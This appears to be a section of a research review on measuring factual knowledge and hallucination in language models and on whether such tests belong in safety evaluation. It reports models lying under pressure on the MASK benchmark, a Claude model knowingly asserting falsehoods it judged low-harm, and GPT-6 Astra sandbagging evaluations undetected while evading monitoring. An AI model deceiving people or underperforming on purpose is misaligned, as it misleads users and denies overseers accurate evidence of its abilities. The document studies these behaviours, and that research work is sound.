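Stored knowledge also affects how well a model searches. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search efficiently. The model must then understand what it finds, which *CCL-XCoT* describes as a weakness in low-resource languages. Regional gaps can also persist when models search. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), which included agents and models with retrieval, found that statements were checked 29.5% more accurately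 on average for the Global North than for the Global South.

In theory, search could remove nearly all of these errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides uncertainty about a correct output into a part that more context can remove and a part that depends on taste. Factual questions have only the first part, so retrieval raises the highest reliability a model could reach on them. HalluHard shows that models can still fall well short of that limit.

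### Errors that build up in long answers

A forecast based on short questions may also underestimate hallucination in long conversations. In HalluHard's three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task. Majumdar's theory predicts a related difference within a single output, where accumulated error stays limited if each part depends mainly on nearby parts, as in code, but can grow if every part depends on much of what came before.

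Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors build up faster in larger models. He had models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, write long answers in English with thinking off. Claude then checked the claims by searching the web. Chakrabarti estimated the share of false or unsupported claims at the start of an answer and how much that share grew, in relative terms, by the end. These are the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of open-ended questions, with the last column calculated from the other two:

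| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The relative rise is largest for the largest model, but that model still makes the fewest unsupported claims at both the start and the end of its answers. The same increase in percentage points is also a larger relative rise when the starting rate is low. In percentage points, the rise is about 9 for the smallest model, peaks at about 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and is about 17 for the largest. The data therefore show that unsupported claims become more frequent as long answers go on, but they don't support the paper's claim that larger models are less reliable overall.

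Unsupported claims also came in runs. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a claim was 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, compared with 1.1 times in the smallest model. Harder parts of a topic could produce such runs without one error causing the next. To test whether errors led to more errors, Chakrabarti waited for a model's first unsupported claim, then used a stronger model to steer it away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. This suggests that many later errors are avoidable, although some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

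Detectors may miss many unsupported claims that directly follow another unsupported claim. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on these claims than on the first in a run, so a fixed threshold would catch fewer of them.

Developers whose products write long answers should therefore measure risk on long answers. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 11% rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer implies about 2 in an answer with 20 claims. The expected number is about 4 if the rate rises steadily to 28% by the end.

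## Whether knowledge measurement belongs in safety evaluation

Developers and governments run safety evaluations to judge whether a model could cause serious harm. Researchers disagree about whether tests of factual knowledge belong among them. False answers can do harm, so forecasting them is useful. But a model also gets a better forecast just by knowing more, which developers want for commercial reasons anyway.

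### Harm from false answers

The best-documented cases come from the courts. In 2023, the US judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists over 2,000 decisions worldwide in which judges have since dealt with material invented by AI. Lee (2026), a barrister, had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in the *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by late October.

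Most decisions in the worldwide database involve people representing themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

These counts don't give an error rate, because they include only fabrications that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without a problem. That number is probably large, since 96% of law firm summer associates in a survey cited by Hicks said they used AI at work. HalluHard does report rates, and found that roughly three in ten of Claude Opus 4.5's claims in law and medicine failed its source check even with search. But its questions were deliberately hard, and the rates don't measure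 how many people would have acted on a false claim.

When a model has no real case to cite and invents a specific, plausible legal precedent, it makes the kind of error that closed-book tests measure. This is the simplest argument for treating knowledge measurement as part of safety, and it applies wherever people rely on answers they don't check.

### Separating lies from errors

Safety researchers also want to know whether models deceive people. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so a test for lying has to establish what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* does this in three steps, using about 1,500 examples written by people:

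1. The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, for instance because its instructions are to defend a company's reputation.
2. The model gets the same factual question three times in neutral form. For yes-or-no facts, it also gets two related questions.
3. A second language model converts each reply into a value, and a program compares the values.

If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Honesty compares the statement under pressure with that belief, while accuracy compares the belief with the truth. One of the benchmark's facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. With invented replies, the scoring works like this:

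| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | Accurate | Honest |
| 11.4% each time | 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| 15% each time | 15% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| 15% each time | 11.4% | Inaccurate | Lie |
| Different each time | 5% | None | Not a lie |

The model's statement in the fourth row is true, but it is a lie because it contradicts what the model believes. The false statement in the last row is not a lie, since the model has no belief for it to contradict. An ordinary test of factual accuracy would not show which statement is the lie.

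In the benchmark's first results, from early 2025, models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. To check the method, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 84% of the time.

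The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict, while a small model that knows very little can hardly lie. This is a reason to measure knowledge alongside honesty, since a low rate of lying means less if the model had no belief on many of the questions.

Some of the benchmark's examples don't depend on facts stored in the model. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt. In one of them, the prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Evaluators don't need to ask what the model believes in those examples. So measuring honesty requires measuring knowledge only when the lie is about something the model learned in training.

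A recent model shows why the distinction between knowledge and honesty still matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same parameters but different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When its instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. Its thinking showed that it recognised these claims as false but considered them "low-harm", so more knowledge would not have prevented them.

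### Knowledge that is itself dangerous

Developers want a model to know as much as possible about most subjects, but not facts that could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the test that researchers commonly use for this dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", and the test consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover facts that are harmless in themselves but that a person or model with dangerous knowledge would probably also know, so publishing the questions doesn't spread the dangerous facts.

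A model can score well on a test of hazardous knowledge just by being good at taking tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer separately.

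O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether a developer could prevent a model from learning such facts. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, some on all of it and some after removing documents about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. A program first flagged documents containing at least two keywords from a list. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training stage. A milder filter had a small classifier review some of the flagged documents and kept the ones the classifier approved. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

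The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without visible options, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents behind ordinary quiz questions, and the model could no longer answer them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to train the removed knowledge back into the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added in post-training.

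But the filter couldn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material. It prevented the models from using the summaries until the researchers also trained them further on relevant text.

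The results come from fairly small models, and a filter that works at 6.9 billion parameters may not work as well at a trillion. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn facts that make up a smaller share of their training text, so a larger model could learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

A high score on a knowledge test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP doesn't measure the ability to cause biological harm, which may also require using tools and interpreting images. Anthropic relies on broader tests, some with human participants, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A knowledge test works best as an early warning, because it is cheap to run and a model that lacks the facts is less likely to be able to help.

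### Knowledge scores as a measure of capability

The main argument against including knowledge tests is that they would give developers credit for safety whenever they built a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this *safetywashing*. To measure its potential extent, they first reduced the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability to one capability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and scores on various safety benchmarks.

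TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Developers often cite it as evidence of truthfulness, but for chat models it mainly measured general capability. Its correlation with capability was 0.81, about as high as the correlation between students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

The choice of metric can make the same property look like capability or like something separate. Calibration is an example. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, and it splits into two parts:

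Brier score = E[(p_c − c)²] + E[p_c(1 − p_c)],

where c is the model's confidence, p_c is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, and E is the average over all answers. The first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, however well or badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 80%, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Lower scores are better:

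| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated but gets the worse score. In Ren and colleagues' data, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with the square root of its calibration part.

The same reasoning applies to closed-book measures. Accuracy is a capability score by definition. The Omniscience Index rises both when a model knows more and when it guesses less, so a higher index doesn't show that a model has become more careful. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it comes closer to isolating the tendency to guess. GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, for example, had nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA but clearly different hallucination rates. Findings from Ren and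 colleagues suggest that this difference between measures is general. The tests of moral knowledge they examined tracked capability, while tests of how models tend to behave did not, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable.

They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring it, and a few pairs of models are too few to measure it. Anyone who proposes the hallucination rate as a safety metric should calculate its correlation with capability across many current models. A model also stops failing the easy questions as it learns more, so two models' rates can be based on quite different questions.

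False answers would still be harmful even if the correlation were perfect. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with how to direct research and whom to credit for progress. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers can better spend their time elsewhere. A hospital choosing a model now, however, needs to know the risk of a false answer on the subjects its staff will ask about, regardless of whether safety work or the model's size reduced that risk.

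The objection does not apply to hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues scored the WMDP benchmark so that less dangerous knowledge counted as safer, and found correlations with capability from −0.81 to −0.88. More capable models tend to score worse, so a developer can't improve the score just by making a model more capable.

### Guessing, search and hidden knowledge

A second objection is that a model can gain knowledge and become less cautious at the same time. On closed-book questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Accuracy alone would show an improvement, but the net score was slightly lower, with the difference within the margin of error.

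This is a good argument against using accuracy alone, but not against measuring knowledge. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while the hallucination rate doubles from 30% to 60%, the risk of a false answer stays at 12%. An evaluator needs both numbers to see that the risk has not fallen. Users may even be worse off if they check a generally reliable model's answers less often.

The HalluHard results and the prosecutor's invented case suggest that, for now, the facts in a model's parameters matter even when a product can look facts up, because models with search still state falsehoods. Evaluators should test a product with the tools its users will have, and keep closed-book tests for explaining the errors and for products that run without search.

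For dangerous facts, web search weakens the case for closed-book testing more directly. A filtered model that can find a paper can use it, so a low WMDP score is a poor guide to what the model can do with web access. O'Brien and colleagues add that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it themselves, which limits how much harm the model adds. Filtering therefore helps most when the knowledge is hard to find or assemble.

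The hardest objection to answer is that a model may know more than its test score reflects. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons can score badly on a test of hazardous knowledge without losing any of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 similarly appeared to know far less than its predecessor because it abstained more. An evaluator who mistakes refusals for ignorance will underestimate what someone could extract by removing the safeguards.

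Further training can help distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text with nothing about weapons in it, the models with circuit breaking quickly began to answer the hazardous questions again, because they had kept the knowledge. The filtered models had never stored it, so their scores didn't change. Developers can also test a version without safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" models Anthropic makes for this purpose.

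These checks assume that the model is trying to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This finding is about what Astra can do under instruction and gives no sign that it hides knowledge on its own initiative. Still, it means that a low score on a dangerous subject is weaker evidence of ignorance than a high score is of knowledge. Activation probes and brief further training could reveal some hidden knowledge, but neither can prove that a model knows nothing more.

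### What developers disclose

Two system cards from September 2026 show how much disclosure varies. Both companies report on false answers, but they measured different things:

| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The public part of AA-Omniscience, without search | Past conversations in which users had reported factual errors |
| Measures | Shares correct, incorrect and abstained, and a net score | Share of replies with any error, and share that repeat the reported error |
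| Abstention on factual questions | Reported | Not reported in the hallucination section |
| Compared with an earlier model | More correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5 | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI's test is closer to real use because its questions come from users. But they come only from conversations that had already gone wrong, so OpenAI warns that the results are not the error rates users should expect. The results also can't show whether Astra made fewer errors because it knew more or because it declined more often. Anthropic's figures do distinguish between these two causes, though for short questions that few people would ask.

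In one test reported in Astra's card, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. The test measures whether a model admits that it couldn't check something, which a closed-book score doesn't measure.

OpenAI also reports a score of 64.7 for Astra on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical uses, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders judge each reply against a list of criteria, so the score reflects overall quality and doesn't translate into a rate of false medical statements. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores nearly three weeks after publication because it had configured the test incorrectly.

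Scores on the same benchmark can also differ between evaluators. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, equivalent to 57 on the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis's September results included Fable 5.1, which has the same parameters, but no model scored above 44. Anthropic used only the public questions, and Fable has extra safeguards that can pass a question to another model. Differences in prompts or grading could also contribute to the gap. Whatever the cause, a buyer can't safely compare one company's published score with another evaluator's.

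### What laws and official evaluators ask for

Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Both address severe risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, so tests of hazardous knowledge clearly fall within their scope.

Ordinary factual accuracy plays a much smaller role in safety evaluation. The EU code, as published in July 2025, lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model traits that developers should consider when looking for systemic risks, but it sets no specific test or limit for it. Neither the code nor the California act requires developers to publish a closed-book hallucination rate, and Anthropic doesn't describe its own test as a legal requirement.

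Official evaluators have taken a direct interest in dangerous facts. Several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked on *Deep Ignorance*, which studied whether a model can be kept from learning about biological threats. That is a very different question from whether a model invents court cases. For ordinary facts, the public depends mostly on what developers choose to report and on private evaluators such as Artificial Analysis.

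### Which measurements bear on safety

Knowledge measurement belongs in safety evaluation, but most of the headline numbers don't. The useful dividing line is whether a result could change a decision about how to release or use a model:

| Measurement | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | Capability only, but needed to calculate risk and interpret abstentions |
| Stored bits or estimated parameter count | Capability only |
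| Hallucination rate | Direct, if reported with accuracy |
| Risk of a false answer by topic | Direct for a particular use, even though knowing more also lowers it |
| Calibration error | Direct, if the metric doesn't also reward accuracy |
| Honesty under pressure | Direct, but a lie about a stored fact requires evidence that the model knows better |
| Accuracy on hazardous questions | Direct as a warning; a low score alone doesn't show that the model is safe |

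The case for including knowledge measurement in safety evaluation is strongest for hazardous knowledge, where the possible harm is severe and the risk increases as models generally improve. For everyday facts, the case depends on how the model is used, because a false answer in a court filing or a treatment plan can do much more harm than one in a pub quiz. A single average score over all subjects hides this difference.

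Developers could supply most of the missing information with little extra work. They already grade every answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention when they run these tests. If they published all three shares for each topic, along with the prompt and the tools the model had, a hospital or law firm could calculate its own risk, and researchers could check whether a better score came from more knowledge or less guessing.
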